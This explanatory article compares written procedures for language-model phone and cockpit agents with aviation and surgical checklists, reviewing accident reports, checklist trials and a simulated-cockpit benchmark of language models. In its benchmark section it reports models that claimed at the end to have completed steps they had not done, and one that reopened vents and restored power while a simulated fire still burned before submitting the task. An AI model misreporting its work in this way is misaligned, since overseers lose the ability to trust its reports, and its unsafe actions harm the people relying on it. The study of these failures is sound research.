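# Written procedures for language-model agents compared with aviation and surgical checklists

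## What checklists and language-model agents are

A checklist is a short written list of actions or checks that trained people use while they do a task. Airline crews use several on every flight, and surgical teams have their own. Software developers have borrowed the idea for agents, which are programs in which a large language model repeatedly receives information about a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. The developer writes out the steps of a task and includes them in the model's input. These steps may not help an agent as much as a checklist helps a crew. Pilots have years of training and a colleague who checks their work, while an agent may have neither, or only partial substitutes.

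### Checklists in cockpits and operating rooms

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a procedure as a prescribed sequence of actions or decisions that serves a stated objective, and it classes the checklist as a special type of procedure (*Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers*, 2017). A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written sequence of steps for a recurring task. At an airline, SOPs are tested procedures that every crew applies in the same way, and they include checklists.

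A normal checklist is one that crews use on every flight. Before engine start, for example, the pilots first set the switches and levers from memory, moving across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. They then go through the checklist, which contains only some of the items in the flow, mostly the critical ones. It also has items that let the crew confirm several actions at once. If all the engine readings are good, for instance, the crew must have done the whole start sequence correctly.

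Pilots use a non-normal checklist for a fault or an emergency. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wrote in 2000 that abnormal and emergency checklists help pilots with less familiar situations, while normal checklists confirm that they have done routine actions. With a non-normal checklist, the crew usually reads an item, carries it out and goes on to the next.

There are thus two ways of using a checklist, do-then-verify and read-then-do, and the industry has several names for each. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, or CASA, in *Aircraft checklists* (2024), speaks of using a list as a "checklist" or as a "worklist". In their NASA field study, Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, prefer "challenge-response" and "do-list". (Confusingly, CASA applies "challenge and response" to any checklist that one pilot reads out and another answers, whichever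 way they are using it.)

The two methods differ in how many chances a crew has to catch a slip. In do-then-verify, the pilots configure the aircraft from memory and then check the important items against the list. The FAA advises airlines not to rely on a checklist to prompt a change such as lowering the landing gear. Instead, the crew should lower the gear at a set point on the approach and use the list only to confirm it. In read-then-do, the pilots perform each item as it is read, so there is no earlier pass from memory. Degani and Wiener warn that a mistake can then easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence.

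Regulators nonetheless want read-then-do for most emergencies. The aviation-safety firm PRISM, in *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), quotes a US order that inspectors should not approve do-then-verify for non-normal or emergency procedures unless the airline has substantial evidence that it works there. This is probably because pilots don't handle failures such as a failed inverter often enough to have a reliable flow for them. The exception is actions that cannot wait, which pilots memorize. The FAA recommends fewer than three such memory items in any procedure, with no branching decisions among them.

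In a two-pilot cockpit, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The pilots can swap roles during a flight but must say so aloud. In CASA's sample exchange before landing, the pilot flying calls for the checklist by name, the pilot monitoring reads "landing gear", and the pilot flying answers "landing gear down". If the answer does not satisfy the pilot monitoring, the checklist stops until they resolve the problem. CASA's engine fire example adds a check before anyone touches anything. The pilot flying announces a left engine fire light and names the checklist, and the pilot monitoring looks to see that it is the left one, then confirms it or calls "STOP!". The pilot flying does the immediate actions from memory, and the pilot monitoring reads out the rest on request.

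Surgery has checklists similar to both of these. *Transforming surgical care and safety* describes the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist as 19 items that the team goes through at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the mark on the surgical site and the count of sponges and instruments.

A crisis checklist guides the team through an emergency that any one practitioner seldom meets. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* gives cardiac arrest and severe haemorrhage as examples. The checklist is meant to reduce the team's mental load, but *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid on the management of ST-elevation* notes that some clinicians doubt a manual can cover how complicated and unpredictable such patients can be.

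### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many current models take images as well as text, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "language model" to include them. That wider sense is useful here because phone agents mostly work from screenshots.

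A language model's context is all the text and images it receives when it produces its next output. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions, meaning that the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model can therefore use a detail from the second screen of a task on the ninth only if that detail is carried forward in the context.

A developer who wants a model to handle a new task has two main options, fine-tuning the model or putting helpful material in its context. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which makes a lasting change to its weights. Putting material in the context leaves the weights alone. If the material changes the model's behaviour, that is in-context learning, and the change lasts only as long as the material is there. Standard operating procedures (SOPs) pasted into the context and skills can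 work only through in-context learning. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads into its context when it meets a certain kind of task.

However, the model has already been trained before it receives the SOP. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent trained in three stages. The first stage included many single screenshots, each paired with an action. The агent was then fine-tuned on complete successful runs, and finally it learned by trial and error on hundreds of real phones. It scored 84.9 on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that runs on simulated devices. This training is roughly comparable to a pilot's, and a model like that can do a good deal on a phone without a procedure, but it may not be able to navigate a particular hospital's app.

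Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles the context, passes the model's output to the tool that carries it out, tracks the state of the task and calls the model again. For a phone agent, the tools are taps, scrolls and typing. At each step in *Imagine to Act* (2026), the agent receives the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running history of progress, and selects a single action. The software executes that action on the Android phone and adds the new screenshot and a new line of history to the record for the next step.

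The model's output is usually short structured text. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) reproduces a prompt that permits fifteen actions, including click, type, swipe, wait, open an app, complete the task and abort with a reason. To tap the screen, the model must return the word CLICK and a pair of coordinates between 0 and 1000.

*MOBILEAGENT* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study at the Chinese company Ant Group, put standard operating procedures (SOPs) into a phone agent's prompt. One of its examples is booking a hospital appointment. Suppose a user wants to see a urologist on Thursday morning, and the developer has put this SOP in the prompt: open the hospital's app, go to registration, choose the department, choose a time, show the user the consent notice, then pay. The run below is invented, but its actions follow the format of the fifteen-action prompt.

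| Step | Newest screenshot | History so far | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Nothing yet | Open the app "City Hospital" |
| 2 | The app's front page | Opened the app | CLICK at [260, 410], on "Outpatient registration" |
| 3 | A list of departments | Opened registration | CLICK at [500, 635], on "Urology" |
| 4 | A calendar of free slots | Chose urology | CLICK at [720, 480], on Thursday at 9:30 |

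The goal and the SOP stay the same in the context at every step, while the screenshot and the history change. Nobody ticks off the SOP's items, so the model has to work out the next one from the history and the screenshot. When the consent notice appears, an agent like the one Ding and colleagues built stops tapping, shows the notice to the user in a chat window and waits for an answer. Until then, a single model reads the steps, carries them out and judges whether they worked, which is work that two people would share in a cockpit.

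### Reminder, instruction and binding rule

People use the word "procedure" for texts that serve different purposes. Some are reminders for a person who already knows the task. "Landing gear – Up", one of CASA's model checklist items, would not help a passenger who had to take the controls, because it relies on the pilot knowing where the lever is, when to move it and what it feels like when the gear has not retracted. In a 1986 policy that Degani and Wiener quote, the US airlines' trade association wanted normal checklists to contain only the minimum cues that a trained crew member needs. CASA considers the full version of a checklist, with its notes and warnings, unsuitable for use in the aircraft.

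Instructions are for somebody who does not know the task, so they must include what a reminder leaves out. Airlines' expanded checklists, which pilots study in training, do this by explaining a checklist's steps in more detail. The practice requests that vivo AI Lab wrote for its phone agent show the same difference. One request names every tap needed to get an English translation pack, from the settings page to the download button, while another just asks for the pack. An agent that can find the route by itself gets little from the longer request. Ding and colleagues define an SOP as detailed instructions that keep complex work consistent and good.

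Rules bind whoever acts, expert or beginner. The US regulation on cockpit checks, which Degani and Wiener reprint, requires airlines to provide approved procedures and states that the flight crew "shall follow them". In Australia, according to CASA, a pilot who breaks the requirements and limitations in the flight manual commits a strict-liability offence, so a prosecutor need not prove intent. But this duty covers only the parts of the manual that an aviation authority has approved, and an operator may write its own equivalent procedures if it stays within the aircraft's approved limits. One airline's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) uses MUST for obligations that allow no deviation, and SHOULD and RECOMMENDED for weaker instructions.

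One card can do more than one of these jobs. A normal checklist is worded as a reminder but is also a legally binding rule. A non-normal checklist is closer to instructions, because the crew may never have seen the fault outside a simulator, but its readers are still trained pilots and it still binds them. Prompts for phone agents also combine these jobs. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, the prompt lists the actions the model can take and prohibits it from declaring the task complete before carrying it out.

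An SOP can serve as a reminder, a set of instructions or a rule, and developers seldom label which. The comparison between agents and flight crews depends largely on this distinction. In the hospital example, if the agent can already book appointments in the app, the SOP is a reminder and is useful only if it stops the agent from dropping a step. If the app is new to the agent, the SOP is a set of instructions, and the result depends on in-context learning and on whether whoever wrote it got the steps right. If the hospital insists that patients see the consent notice before they pay, that line is a rule, and a booking made without showing the notice first is a failure even if it is otherwise correct.

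Researchers therefore need more than one measure. Adherence is how closely the agent's actions match those the procedure prescribes. Grounded success requires both a correct result and evidence that the agent carried out the prescribed steps, by whatever measure the study uses. An agent that finds a shortcut through the search box might score well on results but badly on adherence and grounded success. Skipping the prescribed steps hardly matters if the procedure is a reminder, but whether the agent followed them may be all that matters if the procedure is a rule.

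Every procedure rests on assumptions, and aviation manuals tend to state them. The normal procedures in the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* are written for a trained crew and assume that all systems operate normally. Crews have other checklists for anticipated system failures. An unanticipated situation is one in which an assumption behind the written procedure is false, as when a hospital has moved urology to another branch and the department no longer appears in the list of departments. An agent can drop a reminder that no longer applies and look for an alternative to an instruction that doesn't work, but it must follow a rule unless the SOP includes an exception.

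## Whether a checklist improves results in operating rooms and cockpits

Accidents that followed skipped checklists are one reason to think checklists matter. On 16 August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 skipped a checklist and took off from Detroit with the flaps and slats retracted. These are movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wing, which a jet extends to get enough lift at low speed. The aircraft hit a light pole about half a mile past the end of the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground.

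The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps. The first officer should have read out "flaps", checked the handle, the indicator and the slat light, and called the setting. The captain should then have checked the indicator and repeated the setting. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist, and the first officer was supposed to ask about it if the captain was slow, but the cockpit recording contains neither the call nor the question. As they taxied, the first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the runway the airport had just switched to, and the captain missed a turn. A takeoff warning should have sounded, but it had no electrical power, and investigators never found out why.

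The airline had added the flap check to the taxi list in 1985 and for a time kept it on the before-takeoff list as well, but it deleted the duplicate in December 1986, eight months before the accident. On the night of the accident, the crew went through most of the short before-takeoff list. The older version would have given them a second chance to check the flaps and might well have saved them.

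The accident shows how much one check can matter, but not how much checklists help in general, because a crew that skips a list and lands safely doesn't end up in an accident report. At the board's public hearing, a NASA psychologist who had been observing volunteer airline crews in a realistic simulator testified that crews' checklist use was related to how many errors they made. Those who worked "by the book", with one pilot reading and the other answering, tended to perform better. However, the project was unfinished, and the more effective crews also talked more and acknowledged more of what they heard, so perhaps good crews are simply good at both using checklists and communicating.

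In its recommendations on *Northwest Airlines Flight 255*, the NTSB asked the FAA to insist on rigorous use of checklists and to speed up guidance on training crews as teams. It also called for a research group to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist improved performance. Little guidance existed at the time, and a management professor told the hearing that the engineering handbooks contained hardly any advice beyond making the type visible and the list easy to handle. Degani and Wiener's NASA field study came out two years after the recommendations.

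The board did not study whether crews perform better with a checklist than without one. That comparison would be difficult on US passenger flights because airlines must provide approved cockpit procedures. Researchers could make it in surgery because many hospitals had no such checklist until about 2008.

### Three studies of the surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after they introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative records to make the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland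 and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals. In the table, "not significant" means that chance could fairly easily have produced the difference.

| Study | Number before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 operations | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
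| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 2,263 operations | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

Besides introducing the checklist, each of the eight hospitals had a local investigator to lead the project and a full-time data collector, and its administration had to support the project. Staff learned the checklist from lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Complications fell at every hospital, although the fall was significant at only three. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during the year could have contributed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room made no difference to the result, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because the teams knew about the project either way.

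The Norwegian trial addresses some of these problems. Haugen and colleagues drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, a few weeks apart. They compared each specialty's results before and after it started, and the staggered schedule made it harder to mistake a general improvement for an effect of the checklist. The figures in the table cover only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. Leaving out the rest could exaggerate the benefit, but the complication rate was still only 12.4% when the researchers counted every operation after the switch, including those where the team had skipped some or all of the checklist.

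The patients treated before and after the checklist was introduced differed considerably. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% after it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness and several other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. But they randomized only five specialties and did not account for the tendency of patients within a specialty to resemble each other, so the result is probably less certain than one would expect from thousands of operations.

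*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) summarizes a smaller trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not change. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group. They may also have carried habits from checklist operations into the others, which would have made the checklist look less useful than it was.

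### Why Ontario found so little

The Ontario study is so large that its result is hard to dismiss. Its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. In Ontario, the checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but it almost certainly did not halve deaths.

The Ontario study and the eight-hospital study both compared patients before and after adoption, so study design explains less of the gap between their results than it might seem to. The studies differ more in which hospitals they covered. Urbach and colleagues included nearly every hospital in the province that did surgery, whereas a project like the eight-hospital one needs hospitals willing to take part in safety research. Including nearly every hospital also avoids publication bias. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications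 after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a clear success.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain from a checklist, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. Yet among inpatients, who were at greater risk, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either. Administrative records are much less likely to miss deaths than complications.

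Another possibility is that many Ontario teams had the checklist without really using it. The health ministry had announced that it would publish each hospital's compliance from July 2010, and more than a third of the hospitals started using the checklist in April of that year. Hospitals then reported near-perfect use, never below 98% across the province after June, but staff can tick boxes for checks they have not made. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes a sceptical editorial response by Leape, a Harvard researcher.

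Urbach and colleagues raise this possibility, and cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell sharply among patients whose teams completed it, but not among the others. Much of that difference is probably due to which patients got a full checklist. A team trying to stop a haemorrhage has less time for one, and its patient is more likely to die with or without it.

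Ontario did not require formal team training, which critics could reasonably blame for the result. But 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or an educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than the later ones. These facts aren't conclusive, since a programme might be a single lecture, but they count against the idea that Ontario's hospitals failed only because they were ordered to use the checklist. In a reply published by Longwoods, a group of clinicians objected to the study's methods and worried that the study would harm patients. Some of them had helped to introduce the checklist in Canada, so they knew the rollout well but also had a stake in it.

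*Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues) describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina in which each hospital set up a team of clinical and executive leaders. Its premise was that a checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. The death rate after surgery at the fourteen participating hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while at the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.5% to 3.71%, according to *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* in Becker's ASC Review. This is encouraging, and unlike the eight-hospital study it includes a comparison group. But hospitals that volunteer for a long safety programme may well be improving in other ways too.

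Better implementation can change what surgical teams do. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* reports that after two academic hospitals redesigned and relaunched their checklist, staff completed more of the items and carried them out more faithfully. The evidence that patients also did better was only exploratory.

Pooled studies show a benefit from the checklist, but a smaller one than in 2009. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In these, deaths were about a quarter lower with the checklist, and complications were roughly 27% to 44% lower. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as critically low because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and assessed publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were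 also observational. A reduction in deaths of 11% to 20% would fit the confidence intervals of all three meta-analyses and of the Ontario study. That range is probably a better estimate than the near-halving at the eight hospitals, but it may still be too high if hospitals with disappointing results tended not to publish them.

### Checklists for a crisis in the operating room

Guiding staff with a checklist is harder in a crisis than in routine surgery, because they may not have seen the emergency for years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*, surgical teams normally handled such emergencies from memory, while pilots would use a checklist.

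Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested whether checklists help surgical teams manage crises. They brought teams from three hospitals into a simulated operating room and randomly assigned each team to manage half of its crises with a set of checklists and half from memory. HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises* reports that 17 teams took part in 106 simulated crises. The scenarios, which NEJM Clinician lists, included a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream, a haemorrhage that led to a dangerous heart rhythm, and a stopped heart.

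In simulated operating room crises, teams missed life-saving steps 75% less often with crisis checklists, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations*. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient.

This is a large effect, and the design is stronger than in any of the studies of routine surgery. The same teams worked both with and without the lists, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the effect. But the researchers measured whether teams carried out recommended steps, which are what a crisis checklist sets out, and no real patient's survival was at stake. Every scenario also had a matching list, although teams still had to recognize the crisis and find the right page. The trial therefore cannot show how a list affects a team whose patient has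 a problem that no list covers, or two problems at once that call for different treatment.

Later simulations have had mixed results. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* (2020), a review of a decade of research, includes a 2017 study by Everett and colleagues in which checklists for critical events improved neither medical management nor teamwork. In a 2018 study by Hardy and colleagues, a checklist for malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics, improved non-technical skills, but the group that used it also reported more stress. The benefit of a crisis checklist probably depends on the checklist, the staff and how much they have practised with it.

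### The text and the team

A checklist can help by reminding people of steps they would otherwise leave out. The routine of using it can also help, by making people stop, introduce themselves, discuss what might go wrong and perhaps feel more able to challenge a senior colleague. The surgical checklist was meant to help in both ways, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Two hospitals in the eight-hospital study show how hard it is to explain why results improved. At one, in a low- or middle-income country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The card has an item on antibiotics, so fewer omissions could account for much of this. But the card was not the only change, since three of the eight hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. At another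 hospital, in a high-income country, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues measured. That share barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

That second hospital had not held formal team briefings before the study, and the checklist required them, so better communication might explain the improvement. The Hawthorne effect or a change unrelated to the checklist might also explain it. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams at any of the hospitals held their briefings.

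If a checklist works through its individual items, it should mostly improve the outcomes those items address. Sotto, Burian and Brindle (2021), in *Impact of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist Relative to Its Design*, found this pattern when they pooled earlier reviews. Deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, was the only outcome after surgery that was not better with the checklist, and the WHO list has no item on preventing clots. The Norwegian trial fits this pattern less well, because urinary infections halved from 2.8% to 1.4% although the WHO list has no item on those either. Better teamwork could explain this, or the patients may have been at lower risk to begin with.

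Direct measurements of teamwork have given mixed results. In a survey alongside their trial, Haugen and colleagues did not find the expected improvement in safety culture, though staff said they could handle complex situations better with the checklist. The researchers also saw teams begin to pause, introduce themselves and hold briefings, so behaviour may have changed before attitudes did. Another survey in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, by Haynes and colleagues in 2011, found better teamwork after a checklist programme. The effect on teamwork remains unclear partly because researchers have seldom recorded how teams use the checklist. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reports that there is little literature on how teams complete it and how this relates to its effect.

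The crisis simulations separate the effect of the checklist's text from the effect of changes in teamwork better than the hospital studies do, because the team stayed the same and only the presence of the list varied. They are good evidence that a text can prevent omissions by people who are trained to act on it. They are also the closest of these studies to putting an SOP in an agent's context, which adds a text without adding a colleague, a briefing or a pause. The programmes in the eight hospitals and South Carolina changed how whole teams worked, so their figures are a poor guide to what the text would achieve alone.

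## How well language models perform emergency procedures from memory

Checklists exist largely because trained people leave out steps they know. *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* (Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, 2003) points out that the crew of Northwest 255, who forgot to set the flaps, had remembered to do so on many earlier flights. Surgical teams make similar omissions, such as leaving forceps inside a patient (Dismukes, 2012). If language models also omit steps they know, a written procedure might help them in the same way. But a short reminder will do little if they fail because they never knew the steps, in which case they need instructions.

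Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested 12 language models on emergencies in simulated light aircraft. The models had no emergency-procedure text and no tool for looking it up, and the prompt told them to recall the procedures from their own aviation knowledge. The results therefore reflect recall and execution, and don't show how well a model follows a checklist.

### The simulated cockpit

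The Beihang University researchers built their tasks from the pilot's operating handbooks of two aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S, which has fixed landing gear, and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180 Seminole, which has retractable gear. The model acts as pilot monitoring. A simulated captain flies the aircraft, gives the model its assignment at the start and does not intervene after that. The model can read instruments, set switches and levers, look up weather and regulations, and submit the task when it has finished. The prompt includes a warning that normal readings alone do not mean the procedure is complete.

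A model can change some parts of the cockpit only indirectly. For example, it cannot set an engine fire to "out", because the software does that only after the model has made the right settings. The software also carries out unsafe actions without warning the model, and a model that later reverses one has still broken the rule.

Yuan and colleagues used the handbooks to make 12 emergency scenarios, which they varied to produce 73 tasks with a total of 259 safety constraints. One constraint prohibits shutting down the Seminole's working engine when the other has failed. Each task also has goals, some of them critical, meaning that the procedure hasn't done its essential job unless they are met. A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal and breaks no constraint. The model doesn't have to follow a fixed sequence, but some actions work only after others. Each model attempted each task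 three times, for a total of 2,628 runs.

The models' task was harder than a pilot's in one respect, because they had to recall the later items as well as the memory items. Crews need to know only the memory items by heart. A Cessna pilot can read the rest, since Cessna's *Model 172S NAV III GFC 700 AFCS* (2007) requires the handbook to be in the aircraft and available at all times. But the models did not have to fly an aircraft or cope with a fear of dying, and the cockpit paused between their actions.

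Both handbooks are public, so the models may have been trained on them, though Yuan and colleagues could not check. This makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that omits a step may never have been trained on that page, whereas a pilot has almost certainly studied it.

### Mostly safe, often unfinished

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs and on all three attempts for 53.4% of the tasks. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 12.3% of its runs and on all three attempts for 2.7% of the tasks. These were models from 2026 that had to work without the handbook. Newer ones will probably do better.

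Most failures were incomplete procedures. In 1,068 of the 1,604 failed runs (two thirds), the model achieved every critical goal but missed at least one other goal. In another 516, it missed at least one critical goal, and in the remaining 20 it did everything required but broke a safety constraint. Some of the incomplete runs would not have put anyone in much danger. For example, a run could fail because the model left the cabin heat off after the fire was out. Still, about 11% of all runs included at least one unsafe action, and most of those runs were also incomplete.

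Success varied greatly by emergency. Google's gemini-3.5-flash restarted the Cessna's engine correctly in every run of that scenario, but it and eight other models never completed an electrical-fire task. On the Seminole's alternator failures, eight of the 12 models succeeded at least 80% of the time.

General aviation knowledge explains only part of the difference between models. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about as well as deepseek-v4-pro. In the cockpit, it succeeded in 18.7% of runs, compared with 46.1% for deepseek-v4-pro. But the questions came from regulations and general flight manuals as well as the two handbooks, so a good score doesn't show that a model could recall any particular emergency procedure.

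### Steps that a model does in one run and omits in another

Yuan and colleagues tested whether models were omitting steps they could do. For each handbook step that a model left out of a failed run, they checked the same model's other two runs of the same task. Each model had carried out between 44.4% and 89.2% of its omitted steps in at least one of those runs, and for 10 of the 12 models the figure was above half. It was 88.0% for GPT-5.6-sol, which had only 25 recorded omissions.

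This looks a lot like a slip of memory. Nowinski and colleagues read 1,299 incident reports from US airline operations in 2001 and found 75 that described memory failures by pilots. In 74 of them, the pilots had forgotten to do something they meant to do, and in the other they had remembered a fact wrongly. The reports were voluntary, so the sample may not be typical, but experienced pilots seldom forget how to lower the landing gear and more often forget to lower it at the right moment.

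Thirteen of those crews landed without clearance, and all but one had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the tower. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to change at once. In the cases that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller had told the crew to change later, at a particular point on the approach. The crews were busy when they reached that point and had no conspicuous reminder. Once they had passed the point where they normally changed, they were even less likely to notice the omission.

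The models' omissions resemble those of pilots but may have different causes. Missing cues, interruptions and strong habits make pilots forget steps, but nobody interrupted the models. Software also picks each piece of a model's output partly at random, a source of variation that pilots lack. Yuan and colleagues set this randomness low but not to zero, so two runs that start identically can differ after a few actions. From then on, the model works from a different history in each run. The researchers did not test how much of the models' inconsistency comes from this randomness.

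Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four models that return their reasoning as text. The most common failure, in 54.4% of these runs, was what they call inconsistent execution. This usually means that the model omitted a step it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, without having mentioned any plan to do it. They used the label "execution drift" when a model listed a step and then dropped it without explanation, or claimed at the end to have done something it hadn't. Execution drift was less common, but it is closer to the case of the pilot who means to call the tower but forgets.

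Carrying out a step once also doesn't prove that a model can recall it reliably. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of turning off a switch in each run. If it omits the step in one run, it has a 75% chance of doing it in at least one of the other two. Ten of the 12 models carried out their omitted steps in another run less often than that. Even these rates are generous, because they include steps that the model did in the wrong order or later undid. It is reasonable to say that GPT-5.6-sol and gemini-3.5-flash, both near 90%, mostly omitted steps they could recall. The other models may have omitted many steps that they could recall only some of the time.

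Some failures recurred on the same tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded three times in a row on 53.4% of tasks, compared with the roughly 38% expected if it had been equally likely to fail on every task. Alibaba's qwen3.7-max was even more consistent in its failures. When it missed a goal or broke a constraint, it did the same in at least one other run of that task 88.3% of the time.

### Plausible reasons for departing from the handbook

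In 39.1% of the 557 failed runs, the model gave a reason for what it was doing and then acted against the handbook. (A run can have more than one label.) This can do a lot of damage, as it did in one deepseek-v4-pro run on an electrical fire in the Cessna.

In such a fire, the pilot first cuts the power because, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod, electricity is the fire's fuel. The pilot turns off the standby battery and then the master switch, which disconnects the main battery and the alternator. Next the pilot shuts off the air from the vents and heater, which could feed the fire or blow fumes into the cabin. The handbook's later steps include using the extinguisher, and the pilot opens the vents to clear the smoke only when sure that the fire is out.

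The model did nearly all of this. It turned off the master switch, closed the vents, shut off the cabin heat and air, used the extinguisher, and turned off the avionics and eight other electrical loads. But it found the standby battery switch set to ARM and left it there, writing that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". That is true of a normal flight, but in the simulation leaving that one switch on ARM was enough to keep the fire burning.

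The model then checked the warning panel five times, and it showed ELECTRICAL FIRE each time. The model wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the vents while the fire was still burning, turned the master switch and both avionics circuits back on, and submitted the task with the warning lit. Those settings broke the safety constraints five times.

The simulation's all-or-nothing rule is crude, since a real fire might have gone out once most of the power was off. But the model had no good reason to conclude that the fire was out. In a different electrical-fire run, it made the opposite mistake with the same switch, leaving the standby battery off while restoring power because the battery "was part of the electrical fire procedure". The handbook's step at that point is to arm the battery again. The model seems to have learned that the switch matters in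 a fire without reliably learning when to turn it off and on.

Other models made some of the same mistakes for the same reasons. Yuan and colleagues found five reasons, across four kinds of emergency, that appeared in the output of at least three of the four models.

| Emergency | Handbook step | What the models did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna electrical fire, still burning | Keep outside air out until the fire is out | Opened the vents | To clear the smoke |
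| Cessna electrical fire, now out | If power is needed, restore cabin heat, standby battery and avionics | Left one or more of them off | Safer to keep them isolated after a fire |
| Cessna high voltage or alternator failure | Turn off the first avionics circuit | Left it on | The crew needs it to navigate and communicate |
| Seminole engine fire | Open the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
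| Seminole propeller turning too fast | Reduce power, propeller speed and airspeed, and keep the engine running | Shut down the engine and turned the blades edge-on to the wind | The propeller's speed control must have failed |

These reasons are understandable. Many people who understood fires but had never read the Seminole's handbook would try closing a flap to starve the fire. A model's written explanation may have little to do with how it chose the action, but three or four models giving the same explanation suggests that they are filling gaps with similar general knowledge.

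Pilots working from memory also add steps that are not in the checklist. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au (2005) asked 16 Boeing 737 pilots to talk through five failures in front of a poster of the flight deck, without telling them that the study was about their memory. Au excluded one pilot who guessed this. Several of the others added steps. After both engines failed, for instance, some would have selected both igniters by hand, although the correct checklist step had already switched both on. Two would have waited three seconds before a restart, a practice they had learned in the military.

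Some additions were reasonable. One pilot wanted to use the electric trim switches against a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail surface that balances the aircraft keeps moving by itself, because the switches had once worked against this fault in flight. This is one reason procedures need rules for when it is acceptable to depart from them.

As models get stronger, unexplained omissions seem to decline faster than departures for which the model gives a reason. Yuan and colleagues read the reasoning of four models. The weakest failed 526 goals and constraints with no visible reason, and the strongest failed 114. Failures with a visible reason fell only from 164 to 117.

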